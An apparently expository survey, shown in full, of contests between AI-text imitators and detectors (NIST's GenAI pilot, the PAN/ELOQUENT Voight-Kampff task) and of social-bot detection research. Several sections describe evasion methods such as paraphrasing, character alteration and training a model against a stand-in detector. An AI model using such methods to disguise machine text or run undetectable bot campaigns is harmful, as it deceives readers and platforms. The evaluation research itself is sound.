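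The rise to 76% has several possible causes besides better detectors. Most of the new machine texts in the final round came from one company and may have been easy to catch. Detector 409 almost perfectly separated at least 12 of that company's new entries from human writing. Five of the original 11 detector teams had dropped out by then, and the weaker ones may have been more likely to leave.

Teams could also adapt their detectors to the test itself. The final test set included all 530 summaries from the second round, so 100 of its 180 human texts had been used before. Teams could see their scores and submit again, and one did so 92 times. Even without the labels, a team could learn from the scores which changes helped on these texts.

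Running the first-round detectors on the final test set would have been a much better check. NIST could not do this itself because it had collected only the detectors' answers, not the programs.

The pilot can't show how detectors would do against current models. The articles for 18 of the 45 topics were too long for GPT-3.5 to process. In the first round, detectors did about equally well against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no statistically significant difference. Both models have since been superseded. NIST's plan for 2026 lists GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples of base models, and newer models have surpassed those too.

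### Prompters and believability

The next contest, the 2026 text challenge, adds a third role, the "prompter". "Generator" teams build a text-writing system, and prompter teams write the instructions for it. On each topic, a prompter must write one prompt that produces an accurate text and another that produces a false or misleading text that the public would believe. NIST (2025) explains that the misleading texts can help train detectors to recognise such material.

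The three-party Turing test compared results with and without a persona for only two models. By running many prompts on many systems, NIST could estimate more generally how much the instructions and the system each contribute. Every generator team must also register with a prompter and submit its own prompts.

Detectors still estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, but they now also give a believability score, which predicts the share of the general public that would believe the text's main message. A score of 0.8 is a prediction that 80% of people would believe the message. NIST plans to check these predictions against the judgements of human readers.

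The planned check doesn't quite match the prediction. Human readers will rate their belief on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.4 to 0.6 means "unsure". An average of about 0.5 could mean that every reader is unsure, or that half are fully convinced and half think the text is nonsense. NIST would have to decide which ratings count as belief before it could compare them with the predicted share of readers who believe the text.

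A change in the revised plan could cause a more serious problem. The 2025 version judged detectors by how well their believability scores matched what people believe. NIST (2026) instead counts it as a success when a detector gives low believability scores to inaccurate or misleading texts. If 80% of readers would believe a false story, a detector that correctly predicts 0.8 would look worse than one that wrongly predicts 0.2. The second detector might be good at spotting falsehoods, but its score would not show that the story was persuasive.

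The revised plan does improve the definition of success for an imitator. The 2025 version counted any AUC of 0.5 or less as success, while the 2026 version counts only an AUC close to 0.5 and states that completely fooling a detector "does not reflect true success in generation". By that standard, entry 95's result against detector 474 would be a failure. However, in mid-2026 NIST's *GenAI* page for the text challenge still listed an AUC of 0.5 or less as success.

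The new definition also has a gap. For prompters, NIST intends to average the AUC over all the prompts submitted with a given generator. If a detector had an AUC of 0.95 on half of a team's prompts and 0.05 on the other half, the average would be 0.5, a perfect score, even though the detector could separate nearly all the texts from human ones. Measuring each result's distance from 0.5 before averaging would prevent this.

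Several other rules address weaknesses of the pilot. Generator and detector teams must submit their programs, which NIST runs on its own servers with a hidden test set. This makes it harder to edit texts by hand or tune a detector to the test, and would let NIST run old detectors on new texts. A generator must add something substantial to an existing model, and unmodified GPT, Claude and Gemini models will serve as baselines. NIST allows only models of US origin, so the results will not show how well detectors handle text from Chinese or European models.

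The challenge is running late. NIST first scheduled the evaluation for April to June 2026, then moved it to two phases between July and October. By the middle of the year, it had postponed the trial run to September and October and removed the dates for both phases. On 25 October, NIST's programme page still described submissions for the trial run as available "soon" and listed publications from the pilot but no results from 2026.

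## The Voight-Kampff task: one lab writes, another detects

Since 2024, the ELOQUENT and PAN labs have run a yearly contest in which ELOQUENT recruits the imitators and PAN recruits the detectors. ELOQUENT tests the quality of language models, and PAN has studied authorship and text forensics since 2007. Both belong to CLEF, a European conference organised around shared evaluation tasks. The labs named the contest after the machine that tells artificial people from real ones in the film *Blade Runner*.

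*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers choose human texts of a few hundred words and have ChatGPT reduce each one to its main points, with a note on genre and tone. The imitators get only these summaries and submit a text of about 500 words based on each, using any model and any instructions. The detectors enter as fixed programs, which the organisers run on their own platform. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, the programs have no contact with the outside world and must judge each text in isolation, so a detector cannot rank the texts against one another as two of the Caltech detectors did. Since the organisers have the programs, they could run old detectors on new texts, which NIST could not do in its pilot.

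The two labs work in parallel, so neither sees the other's entries for that year. Imitators can practise only against earlier detectors or copies of them, and detectors can train only on earlier imitations.

The results are harder to interpret because no person writes a text from the summaries. Each summary is made from a human original and leaves out most of its detail, which the imitator then has to invent. A detector may therefore be recognising text padded out from a list of points, and a person who wrote 500 words from the same list might look odd too. NIST avoided this problem by giving people and programs the same task.

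### Seven versions of the task

Before the first contest, the organisers sorted the possible tasks from easiest to hardest.

| Version | What a detector may receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | One human text and one machine text |
| 2 | One of each, or two texts by the same person |
| 3 | One of each, or two machine texts |
| 4 | One of each, two by the same person, or two machine texts |
| 5 | One of each, two by the same person, or two by different people |
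| 6 | Any of the pairs above |
| 7 | A single text, human or machine |

In version 1, the detector only has to compare. Suppose it gives the human text a 0.6 chance of being machine-made and the machine text a 0.7 chance. It picks the right one, even though it thinks both are probably machine-made. In version 7 it would get the same human text wrong. A detector that scores texts one at a time therefore needs only the right order in version 1, which is what AUC measures. In version 7 it also needs a threshold that suits every kind of writing it might meet. (The three-party Turing test has the form of version 1, and the online game Human or Not? has the form of version 7.)

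### 2024: picking the human from a pair

The first contest used version 1. PAN ran 43 detection systems, 30 from participants and 13 baselines of its own, on 70 variants of the test set. PAN made 65 of these from 272 news articles published in 2021 and their machine-written counterparts. The other five came through ELOQUENT, four from imitators and one that the organisers made with GPT-3.5.

A detector's score was the mean of five measures, minus a penalty for uneven results across the variants. The winner scored 0.924 overall and 0.995 on the unmodified news articles. A high score on the unmodified articles did not guarantee robustness. The detector that came second on them, with 0.985, came 14th overall with 0.727, although PAN had to estimate part of the overall score because the program failed on very short texts.

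Texts cut to 35 words were the hardest for all the detectors. Many also struggled with German texts and with texts in which PAN had altered some of the characters. In one variant, PAN altered only the machine text in each pair, so a detector that looked for odd characters would have been right every time. Yet the alterations made the detectors perform worse, and slightly worse than when PAN altered both texts. The detectors were not looking for this obvious giveaway, just as those at Caltech were not looking for the winning imitator's identical payoffs.

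The imitators did poorly. PAN scored each of their four sets by how far the ten best detectors fell short of a perfect score on average. The hardest set scored 0.049, compared with 0.037 for the organisers' plain GPT-3.5 texts, and the other three scored below that baseline. Every set fooled some detectors some of the time, but none consistently fooled the better ones. PAN's own short texts and texts with altered characters were harder to detect than anything the imitators submitted.

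### How C@1 treats a detector that abstains

In 2025 the organisers went straight to version 7. They reported the imitators' results with C@1, a form of accuracy that allows a detector to abstain by answering exactly 0.5. The standard formula is

C@1 = (1/n) × (n_c + n_u × n_c/n)

where n is the number of texts, n_c the number of correct answers and n_u the number of abstentions. Each abstention earns partial credit equal to the share of all texts that the detector got right. If a detector judges 22 texts, gets 15 right and 3 wrong and abstains on 4, its C@1 is (15 + 4 × 15/22)/22, or 0.81. Had it answered those four and got them all wrong, it would have scored 0.68.

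Bevendorff and colleagues describe the credit as the average accuracy on the remaining cases, which differs from the formula above. Under their description, a detector that answered one easy text correctly and abstained on the other 21 would get a perfect score, while the formula gives it 0.09.

C@1 can reward a detector for withholding its true probability. If a detector gets 90% of its texts right and has not yet abstained, abstaining on a text earns it 0.9 of a correct answer. Abstaining therefore raises its expected score whenever it is less than 90% sure, so a detector that is 80% sure does better to abstain than to report 80%. Another of PAN's five measures discourages abstaining, because it counts every abstention as a missed machine text.

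For a set that contains only machine texts, 1 − C@1 is very close to the share that detectors took for human.

### 2025: an almost perfect detector and a useless one

*Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang et al., 2025) reports on detectors from 24 teams. The best, mdok, had a mean score of 0.99. Averaged over the parts of the test set, it missed 1.8% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. A simple baseline that counts words and short phrases scored 0.92. The organisers say eight teams beat it, but the eighth, "hello-world", matches it on every published figure and was presumably the baseline itself.

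One lower-ranked detector labelled every text machine-made, so it missed no machine texts but had a false positive rate of 1.000. Its mean score was still 0.870, ahead of three other teams, and its C@1 of 0.848 was higher than seven teams', because most of the test texts came from machines and the ranking ignored the false positive rate. The Caltech trial had the same loophole. The detector ranked texts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.864, so the problem was its threshold. NIST's separate scores for human and machine texts would have made it obvious that the detector misclassified every human text.

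### Thirteen sets of imitations, or ten

The 2025 imitators worked from summaries of 22 human texts. The overview's abstract reports 13 sets of imitations, while the main text reports ten experiments by five teams, and the published results cover ten. The detectors must have received 13 sets, apparently with one text missing, because the test set included 285 texts from the imitators. Thirteen sets of 22 would make 286, and ten would make 220. The results therefore leave out three sets, which Bevendorff and colleagues do not identify. The three may have been the organisers' own or extra runs by the same teams.

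| Source of the texts | Share judged human, for each set |
|---|---|
| PJS-team | 63%, 28% |
| HumanAIzers | 61%, 43%, 14%, 8% |
| JUNLP_SS | 47% |
| UTK | 21%, 17% |
| Moa | 18% |
| Human originals | 85% |

The average error across all the detectors was 0.63 on the hardest set, a large success for the imitator. The detectors still judged the human originals to be human much more often than the imitations, whereas in BotPrize and the three-party Turing test, judges rated some imitators human more often than the real people.

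HumanAIzers used the same small model for all four of its sets, so the range from 8% to 61% must come from how the team handled the text. To obfuscate a text, or make its origin harder to detect, some teams changed individual characters, some reworded the model's output, and some instructed the model to adopt a persona or style. HumanAIzers' persona set fooled detectors only 8% of the time. A persona had helped GPT-4.5 greatly with human judges but had made little difference to GPTZero, which, like most of these detectors, relies on patterns in the wording.

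Obfuscated text can get past a detector without looking human. The most effective of the obfuscations PAN tested itself was an automatic paraphrasing program, which often produced long strings of spaces and punctuation marks, and sometimes apparently random words. Even mdok missed 42% of these texts, though a person would have noticed many of them immediately. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes similar but milder faults in the winning team's approach, including awkward phrasing, repetition and grammatical errors.

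### Which human writing looks human

On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 15% of the human originals as AI-written. According to the 2025 overview by Bevendorff and colleagues, all of these errors involved just two texts: an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to large language models.

The detectors must have flagged more than these two texts. Two out of 22 is 9%, so the average could not have reached 15% even if every detector had flagged both. The detector that called everything machine-made must also have flagged the other 20. More plausibly, these two texts were the only ones that most detectors flagged, and individual detectors also flagged various others. In that case, a majority vote would have been right about 20 of the 22.

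Negotiators and lawyers wrote the treaty in formulaic clauses with no individual voice. No machine could have written it in 1992, so the detectors were wrong. The organisers took their originals either from web pages with documented versions from before 2020 or directly from the author. The introduction to language models dates from 2025, so it must have come directly from its author. Its label as human-written therefore depends on the author's word, and the author could have had some help from a machine.

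Two Wikipedia articles and an essay on free software did not draw the same reaction, so formal prose alone was not the trouble. Imitators passed more easily with the essay and the article on saffron than with most other items. Detectors evidently tended to accept this kind of plain explanation as human, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The training data are a better explanation. Of PAN's 9,101 human training texts, 7,300 (80%) were extracts from nineteenth-century fiction. The others were news articles and essays by volunteers. A detector trained on this collection learned that human writing mostly sounds like an old novel, and a treaty doesn't sound like one. The test set suited such a detector, since ten of its 22 originals were written or translated into English before 1930. A contest with more contracts, manuals and minutes of meetings could easily have produced a higher rate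 of false positives. Bevendorff and colleagues also suspect the shift in topic between the training and test texts. The 15% is best read as a result for these 22 texts.

The test set also included 72 essays by volunteers whom earlier researchers had asked to disguise their writing. Detectors still mostly recognised these as human, while machine essays written with comparable instructions or other obfuscations were harder to detect. The organisers point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because the volunteers were hiding their personal habits and nobody had asked them to write like a machine. Still, it suggests that detectors pick up something broader than an individual's style.

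### When the average detector and the best one disagree

Suppose ten detectors judge two imitators. The first imitator fools the best detector 5% of the time and each of the other nine 70% of the time. The second fools the best detector 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. If the score is the average across all ten detectors, the first imitator wins, 63.5% to 31%. Under the Caltech rule, which counts only the best detector's verdict, the second wins, 40% to 5%.

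The 2025 results partly fit this pattern. The imitator seems to have beaten the average detector, which mistook 63% of the hardest set for human writing. The detector mdok missed only 1.8% of machine texts on average over the 11 parts of the test set. If the parts counted equally, it missed at most about 20% of the imitators' texts, even if all its mistakes were there. The organisers did not publish its result on each imitator's set, so nobody can say which imitator would have won under the Caltech rule.

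The average shows how an imitation would fare against a detector picked at random from those entered, which matters to someone facing whatever software a school or publisher uses. The best detector's result is better evidence about the texts themselves, as it was in NIST's pilot.

The choice also affects comparisons between years. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that the best imitator's success rose thirteenfold, from 0.049 in 2024 to 0.654 in 2025 (the corrected 2025 figure is 0.626). But the 2024 figure averages five measures over the ten best detectors, which were given pairs of texts to compare. The 2025 figure uses one measure, averaged over all the detectors, which judged single texts. The imitators probably did improve, but a good part of the rise must come from the change in rules.

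### Many detectors, few imitators

The task drew fewer imitators than detectors, and the imbalance was greater than in NIST's pilot. In 2024, 35 teams registered as imitators but only three took part, while PAN received 30 detectors. In 2025, 49 teams registered as imitators and five took part, compared with 24 detector teams.

Detection is the more inviting job. Detector teams get thousands of labelled texts and working baseline programs, and can measure their progress on their own. Imitator teams get a list of summaries and have to guess how that year's detectors will react. After the 2025 contest, the organisers considered keeping the task open all year to reduce the dropout.

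With so few imitators, a victory for the detectors is weak evidence, because it may only reflect a lack of opposition. The organisers concluded in 2024 that the stylistic fingerprints of language models were hard to hide, but only four sets of texts had tried to hide them, and three of those did worse than plain GPT-3.5. A year later, two teams with more determined methods made the contest harder for detectors, supplying six of the ten published sets, including the two hardest.

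### Texts with two kinds of author

PAN added a second task in 2025 for texts that people and machines had produced together. Detectors had to sort them into six classes. The table gives the winner's recall, the share of each class it labelled correctly.

| Class | Test texts | Recall of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 34,509 | 63% |
| Written by a person, polished by a machine | 43,154 | 85% |
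| Written by a machine, then disguised by a machine | 25,234 | 68% |
| Begun by a person, continued by a machine | 22,802 | 74% |
| Deeply mixed | 12,500 | 95% |
| Written by a machine, edited by a person | 2,557 | 2% |

The winner, a version of mdok, had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the baseline. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of a detector's labels that are right. These scores are averages over the six classes, so the small last class counts as much as the large ones.

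The two-way contests treat every text as either human or machine-made, but one source of test texts in this task was human writing in which a model had changed a set share of the words, sometimes as little as 1%. The six-way scheme counts these texts as machine-polished. In a two-way contest, the organisers would have to count them as either human or machine-made, and any error rate would depend partly on that choice. The best detector also had trouble with this distinction, labelling a third of the purely human texts as machine-polished.

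The last class is the most worrying in practice, because people commonly edit machine-written drafts. The winner recognised only 61 of the 2,557 texts, and no team got above 10%. It labelled 1,002 as human writing polished by a machine, which reverses the roles, and 425 as purely human. The training set had only 1,368 examples of this class, which explains some of the failure.

The success with deeply mixed texts may be less impressive than it looks, because a detector could have done well by recognising where the texts came from. All 12,500 in the test set came from a single collection, whose makers had combined human and machine sentences in fixed patterns.

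*Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the six-way task drew many entries but did not return in 2026. One of the new tasks is to mark a text with a hidden watermark that survives later changes, so that the text can be identified without judging its style.

### The 2026 edition in Jena

The third contest kept the single-text version. PAN's organisers generated their own machine texts by telling models to copy a particular human author, and they promised surprises in the test set. PAN's *Shared Tasks* lists scheduled talks by five detector teams and one imitator team at the conference in Jena, where both labs presented their overviews on 24 September 2026.

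PAN's task page lists the detectors' leaderboard as "TBD". It gives a score of 0.978 for the word-counting baseline on practice texts, but the counts printed beside the scoring rules match the 2025 practice set exactly, so that score probably isn't new. One detector entry, *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), gives a reason to distrust practice scores. In a related PAN task, the team had found that some cues tied to particular models separated the training texts well but never occurred in texts of a new kind. For this contest, it kept only general measures, such as the variety of a text's vocabulary.

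Galat and Rizoiu, whose entries took the first five places, list the top ten imitators' scores in their paper. The scores run from 0.144 for the winner to 0.926 for the tenth entry, and a lower score is better for the imitator. They do not say whether the score is the detectors' average success. If it is, the winning texts passed as human about 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the hardest set of 2025.

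Before the contest, they tested how long an imitator's advantage lasts. They applied the method that had won in 2025 to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the resulting texts fooled a detector trained on PAN's 2025 data 99% of the time. They then retrained a detector on examples of such imitations, and its error fell to 2.5%. The model's unaltered texts fooled this retrained detector far more often than the imitations did. Taken at face value, their figures put that rate at over 70%, so the retrained detector was not a good one in general. Judging by its label, however, the entry that placed third in the contest used the same 2025 method, so the detectors entered in 2026 had evidently not learned to catch it.

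The same experiments provide a real case in which the ranking of two kinds of imitation reversed when the detector's training data changed. The first kind fooled three detectors trained on PAN's data 93% of the time on average, but never fooled a retrained one. The second fooled the three only 19% of the time and the retrained one 85%. Judging by the labels, the second kind finished ninth in the contest, with a score of 0.499.

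Texts that closely copied PAN's human training examples fooled the retrained detectors less than 1% of the time. The texts that did fool them were in styles the training texts hardly covered, and giving the detector about a thousand human examples of one such style did not help. An imitator could therefore win by writing less like the human examples, in styles the detectors had little basis for judging, which is nearly the opposite of what a test of humanlikeness is supposed to reward.

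Tommasel and Rodriguez came sixth and seventh, with scores of 0.320 and 0.338. They had trained a small model to evade a stand-in detector based on mdok. It succeeded 98.5% of the time, up from 1.5% before training, but the real detectors caught it more often. Training also made the model's texts shorter and simpler, with a smaller vocabulary. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that evading a detector does not necessarily make writing more humanlike.

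## Finding bots on social media

On social media, a detector usually judges a whole account, including its profile, posting times and network of followers as well as the text of its posts. Any of these can reveal that software is involved. Researchers use "social bot" to mean an account that software controls wholly or partly, and they have been building programs to find such accounts since about 2010.

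### Thirty-nine bots among 7,038 accounts

In February and March 2015, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a four-week contest to find influence bots, which try to sway opinion on a topic. Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues (2016) describe the contest in *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge*. Most of them belonged to the top three of the six teams. The teams had to find 39 bots that argued for vaccination, about one in 180 of the accounts supplied, without knowing how many there were.

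A team sent the names of suspected bots to a server, which immediately replied "right" or "wrong". The team earned one point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found all 39 bots also got a point for every day left in the contest.

| Team | Correct | Wrong | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
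| Indiana University | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

Speed decided the contest. Finishing a day earlier gained a team as many points as four wrong guesses lost, so Sentimetrix, a software company, could have named 22 more innocent accounts as bots and still won. Even without the speed bonus, a guess with probability p of being right earned p − 0.25(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above 0.2. DARPA had a reason to reward speed, because a campaign does its damage before anyone notices it. A platform that suspended accounts by the same scoring would accept suspending up to four innocent users for each bot it caught.

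Sentimetrix found its first four bots by checking suspicious accounts by hand. The clues included tweets that read like ELIZA's output and profiles with inconsistent details. Bot makers usually create accounts by writing a program and varying its settings, so the bots resemble one another, and they often have the bots follow each other to look popular. Sentimetrix therefore searched for accounts that were similar or connected to the first four, and found 25 more. It then had enough confirmed bots to train a standard classifier on all 29, which found the last ten.

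The server's replies made this possible, since every correct guess became a labelled example, but nobody confirms guesses on a real platform. The scoreboard may also have helped. When DARPA announced that two teams had found every bot, the others could work out the total from the scores and know whether to keep looking. IBM and Boston Fusion finished one day after the University of Southern California, though Subrahmanian and colleagues do not know whether any team used this information.

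Only the detectors competed in DARPA's contest. The bots came from an earlier contest, in autumn 2014, in which teams ran them on Twitter to counter misinformation about vaccines. A company had recorded the activity, and DARPA played the recording back through a simulated version of Twitter. The bots therefore could not change their behaviour when suspected, and their makers gained nothing if they went undetected.

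### From single accounts to groups

Most early detectors judged accounts one at a time. Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University, computes more than 1,000 features of an account and turns them into a score. This works if each bot differs visibly from people, as most did at first. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three waves of bots. First-wave bots had almost empty profiles and few connections. Second-wave bots, from around 2011, had fuller profiles and more followers. Researchers built a classifier that caught them, but it failed on the third wave, which began in about 2016. These bots used stolen names and photographs, had real friends, and mixed a few malicious messages with many harmless ones.

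In an experiment that Cresci recounts, hundreds of experienced social media users also struggled to recognise newer bots, identifying 24% of them compared with 91% of older ones. Platforms had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones.

Researchers responded by judging groups of accounts. One method is to write each account's history as a string of letters, such as T for a tweet, R for a retweet and C for a reply, and look for long sequences that many accounts share. Two people might both produce TTRC by chance, but if 200 accounts share a sequence hundreds of letters long, one program is probably running them all. Researchers also compare when accounts post, or look for dense clusters of accounts that follow and retweet each other.

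Evidence of coordination appears only across a group of accounts. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) note in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* that the accounts in a botnet, a group of bots under common control, may each look genuine. A bot maker can also have them post text that people wrote, so a text detector has no machine-written text to find. The winning imitator in the Caltech trial had a similar weakness, because its identical payoffs were visible only when pairs were compared.

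By 2018, new group detectors outnumbered new single-account detectors in Cresci's survey of more than 230 detectors. Group detectors have their own weaknesses. Comparing every pair of accounts takes about 25 million comparisons for a set the size of DARPA's, and the number grows with the square of the number of accounts. Small or loosely coordinated botnets may leave too little evidence to detect. People also coordinate, so a disciplined group of human campaigners can look like a botnet.

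Cresci also noted that, whatever method they used, researchers built each new detector after a new kind of bot had appeared, so bot makers always had time to operate undetected. He proposed that researchers create the next generation of bots themselves, possibly with two competing neural networks, one that generates fake accounts and one that learns to spot them.

### What language models changed

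Many group detectors look for many accounts posting the same link, hashtag or wording within a short time. A language model can write a different version of a message for every account, in several languages, at almost no cost.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured the effect by planting campaigns written by a language model among real messages from Telegram, a messaging service on which channels broadcast to subscribers. The data covered 195 public channels and 1.07 million messages from March to August 2025, which included the war between Israel and Iran. Detectors based on identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out or dropped the links. A detector that compared meaning across languages could still find loud campaigns, even when the messages were translations of one another, but it missed quiet ones.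 It also wrongly flagged some political perspectives more often than others.

Individual posts also became harder to judge. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) examines fox8, a network of Twitter accounts that posted text from a language model. Two available detectors of AI-written text required at least 1,000 and 250 characters, far more than most tweets contain, so the study had to combine each account's tweets before using either detector.

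### Five days on a platform with adaptive bots

Some newer bots adapt to their detectors, unlike DARPA's recorded bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment with bots that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The experiment took place on DartPost, a platform built for research, because the large social networks forbid such experiments.

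The researchers recruited 225 people in the United States, of whom 86 became active. Each of four campaigns used 20 bots to promote a view, such as that genetically modified food is safe. For five days, participants were supposed to spend at least half an hour a day posting, liking and following, then list any accounts they suspected of being bots. They never learned whether they were right. Meanwhile, an automatic detector scanned the accounts and suspended those it caught.

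Afterwards, La Gatta and colleagues compared the participants' reports with AI detectors and with combinations of the two. The table gives precision and recall for finding the bots.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, reports combined | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.645 |
| Best AI detector trained elsewhere | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.558 |
| Best single AI detector after retraining | 0.739 | 0.708 | 0.719 |
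| Best combination of AI detectors | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.777 |
| Best combination of people and AI | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.795 |

The paper says that it assesses people over all 305 accounts, but the accuracy figures fit a smaller set, made up of the 80 bots and the 86 active participants. The first row then corresponds to 41 bots caught and 20 people wrongly reported, since (41 + 66)/166 is 0.645. Always answering "human" would have scored 0.518 on this set. (The figures for detectors trained elsewhere fit a slightly different set, with 76 people.)

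By the same arithmetic, adding people to the best AI combination helped only slightly. The combination caught 54 bots either way, and the human reports reduced the number of people it wrongly flagged from 11 to 8. La Gatta and colleagues also report that another hybrid method, Meta Voting, had the highest F1 score, 0.801. But the precision and recall they list for it, 0.741 and 0.746, would give only 0.743, which is no better than the best AI-only combination. The conclusion that people and AI do better together is plausible, because the two agreed on individual accounts little more often than they would by chance, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

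Retraining made much more difference. RFS, a detector of the same design as the one that ran on the platform, was right only 47% of the time when trained on one collection of older Twitter bots, and it classified every account as a bot when trained on another. After retraining on labelled accounts from the experiment, it was right 72% of the time. The bots adapted during the five days, but they could not adapt to detectors that the researchers later trained on the recorded data. A platform would also lack the labels used for this retraining.

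Labels also raised the human accuracy figure, because La Gatta and colleagues weighted each participant's reports by how accurate that participant had been in the same experiment. They defend this weighting as a stand-in for the reliability records that a platform could build through audits. When they instead counted any reported account as a bot, accuracy fell to 0.584.

Participants' main weakness was missing bots, since nobody reported 38 of the 80. When several participants reported the same account, they were usually right. Six of the seven accounts with four reports were bots, compared with 47% of accounts with one report. Participants did not improve over the five days, which is unsurprising because they got no feedback. Those who liked and followed more bots were better at spotting them, perhaps because they had seen more of the bots' activity.

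### Imitations of real users' messages

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, made a closer comparison between human and machine posts. They collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages. For each message, they gave a language model a description of the user and the discussion so far, and the model wrote its own reply at the point where the user had replied. In some versions the model also saw the user's earlier discussions. They used two models and two amounts of background, which gave 263,594 pairs of human and machine messages.

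The person and the machine both answer the same post in the same discussion, so they have the same starting point, unlike in the Voight-Kampff task. The imitations were still somewhat shorter than the human replies, averaging 136 characters against 156, and contained fewer links.

The researchers trained detectors on these pairs and compared them with detectors that others had trained on different collections. The main test used Fox8-23, a set of accounts that includes the fox8 bots and was not in any detector's training data. The table gives the AUCs.

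| Detector's training data | Own kind of text | Fox8-23, single messages | Fox8-23, whole accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGTBench (detector OSM-Det) | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| MultiSocial | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Paired messages (RoBERTa) | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Paired messages (mBERT) | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |

The first two detectors were nearly perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but not much better than guessing on single messages from Fox8-23. Trokhymovych and colleagues attribute this to the training collections, whose makers mostly had a model rephrase, polish or expand existing text. A detector can score very well on such texts by learning the traces of rewriting, which a bot that composes its own replies will not leave.

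The second and third rows give the fairest test of this explanation because both detectors started from the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa, but were trained differently. Training on the paired messages raised the AUC from 0.582 to 0.714. This shows that the new training set helped, but not why, since the collections also differ in size, sources and the models that wrote the text. The new training set narrowed the gap between laboratory and platform performance but did not close it, as the new detectors still fell from about 0.97 in the laboratory to 0.72 on the platform.

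Every detector did better when judging whole accounts by the average score of their messages, as detectors generally do with more records. With 20 messages, the mBERT detector already reached about 0.97. Averaging should work less well on an account that a person and a program share, because the human messages lower the average.

Fox8-23 is also an easy test by current standards. Its makers identified the bots through messages that revealed they were language models, so the dataset leaves out bots that avoided such messages, and its text dates from 2023. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that a detector that does well on it may do poorly on today's bots. In their own data, the larger of the two models was harder to detect, and so were imitations based on the user's earlier discussions.

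### The differences that remained

A detector's score gives little information about how machine posts differ from human ones. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) studied these differences in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* because social scientists increasingly use language models to simulate people. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a detector on equal numbers of human and machine replies, so guessing would be right half the time.

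When the models were given only a description of the user, the detector was right at least 85% of the time for every model. The description barely helped, and sometimes made the replies easier to detect than no description at all. Showing the model ten of the user's real replies helped, as did adding relevant earlier posts. With the best settings, the detector's accuracy fell to between 75% and 85% for the models that were hardest to detect. Having each model write 20 replies and keeping the most humanlike one usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but it never fell to 50% for any model.

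The adjustments removed the more superficial differences. On X, the use of hashtags and emojis, which had been among the clearest signs of a machine, lost most of its importance. Average word length then became the most useful feature on all three platforms. Toxicity, meaning insulting or hostile language, remained important on X and Reddit. The models also still differed from people in emotional vocabulary, mainly in positive emotion on X and Bluesky and negative emotion on Reddit.

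These rankings are relative, so word length may have come first partly because the easier clues had disappeared. A high rank also shows only that a feature helps to separate the two kinds of reply, not which kind has more of it. But we can still learn something about social behaviour from the persistence of toxicity and emotion as clues, which we could not learn from a detector's overall accuracy. A simulation of a political argument on Reddit would be misleading if its participants got angry too often or too rarely, even if they used hashtags correctly.

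Pagan and colleagues also found that the settings that made replies harder to detect made them less similar in meaning to what the user had really written. On a scale where 1 is identical, the median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. When they chose among 20 replies, the most humanlike one was rarely the one closest in meaning to the original.

This objection to the models is weaker than it seems, because a person who answered the same post on two different days would probably give different answers too. It is hard to say whether 0.20 is low without knowing how similar those two answers would be. A reply can also be typical of a user without matching the one the user sent. The result does matter for predicting a particular person's reply.

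Eight of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The ninth had 70 billion but was no more humanlike than the smaller model from the same family. Trokhymovych and colleagues found the larger of their two models harder to detect, but the two came from different companies and differed in more than size. Neither study tested the strongest models of its time. Both results depend on detectors trained on the same models and platforms as the test. That advantage largely disappeared for single messages when Trokhymovych and colleagues tested on Fox8-23.

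### Contests with bot builders

In November 2023, McGill University (2023) announced a grant for the computer scientist Derek Ruths to run a social media tournament between bots and detection systems built by developers, students, scientists and artists. The tournament would let researchers watch how advanced bots work. According to McGill Reporter's *Fighting disinformation in Quebec*, the best bots and the best detectors would both win awards, a main aim was to improve detection in French, and Ruths hoped to start in the second half of 2024. No results seem to have appeared, and it is unclear whether the contest took place.

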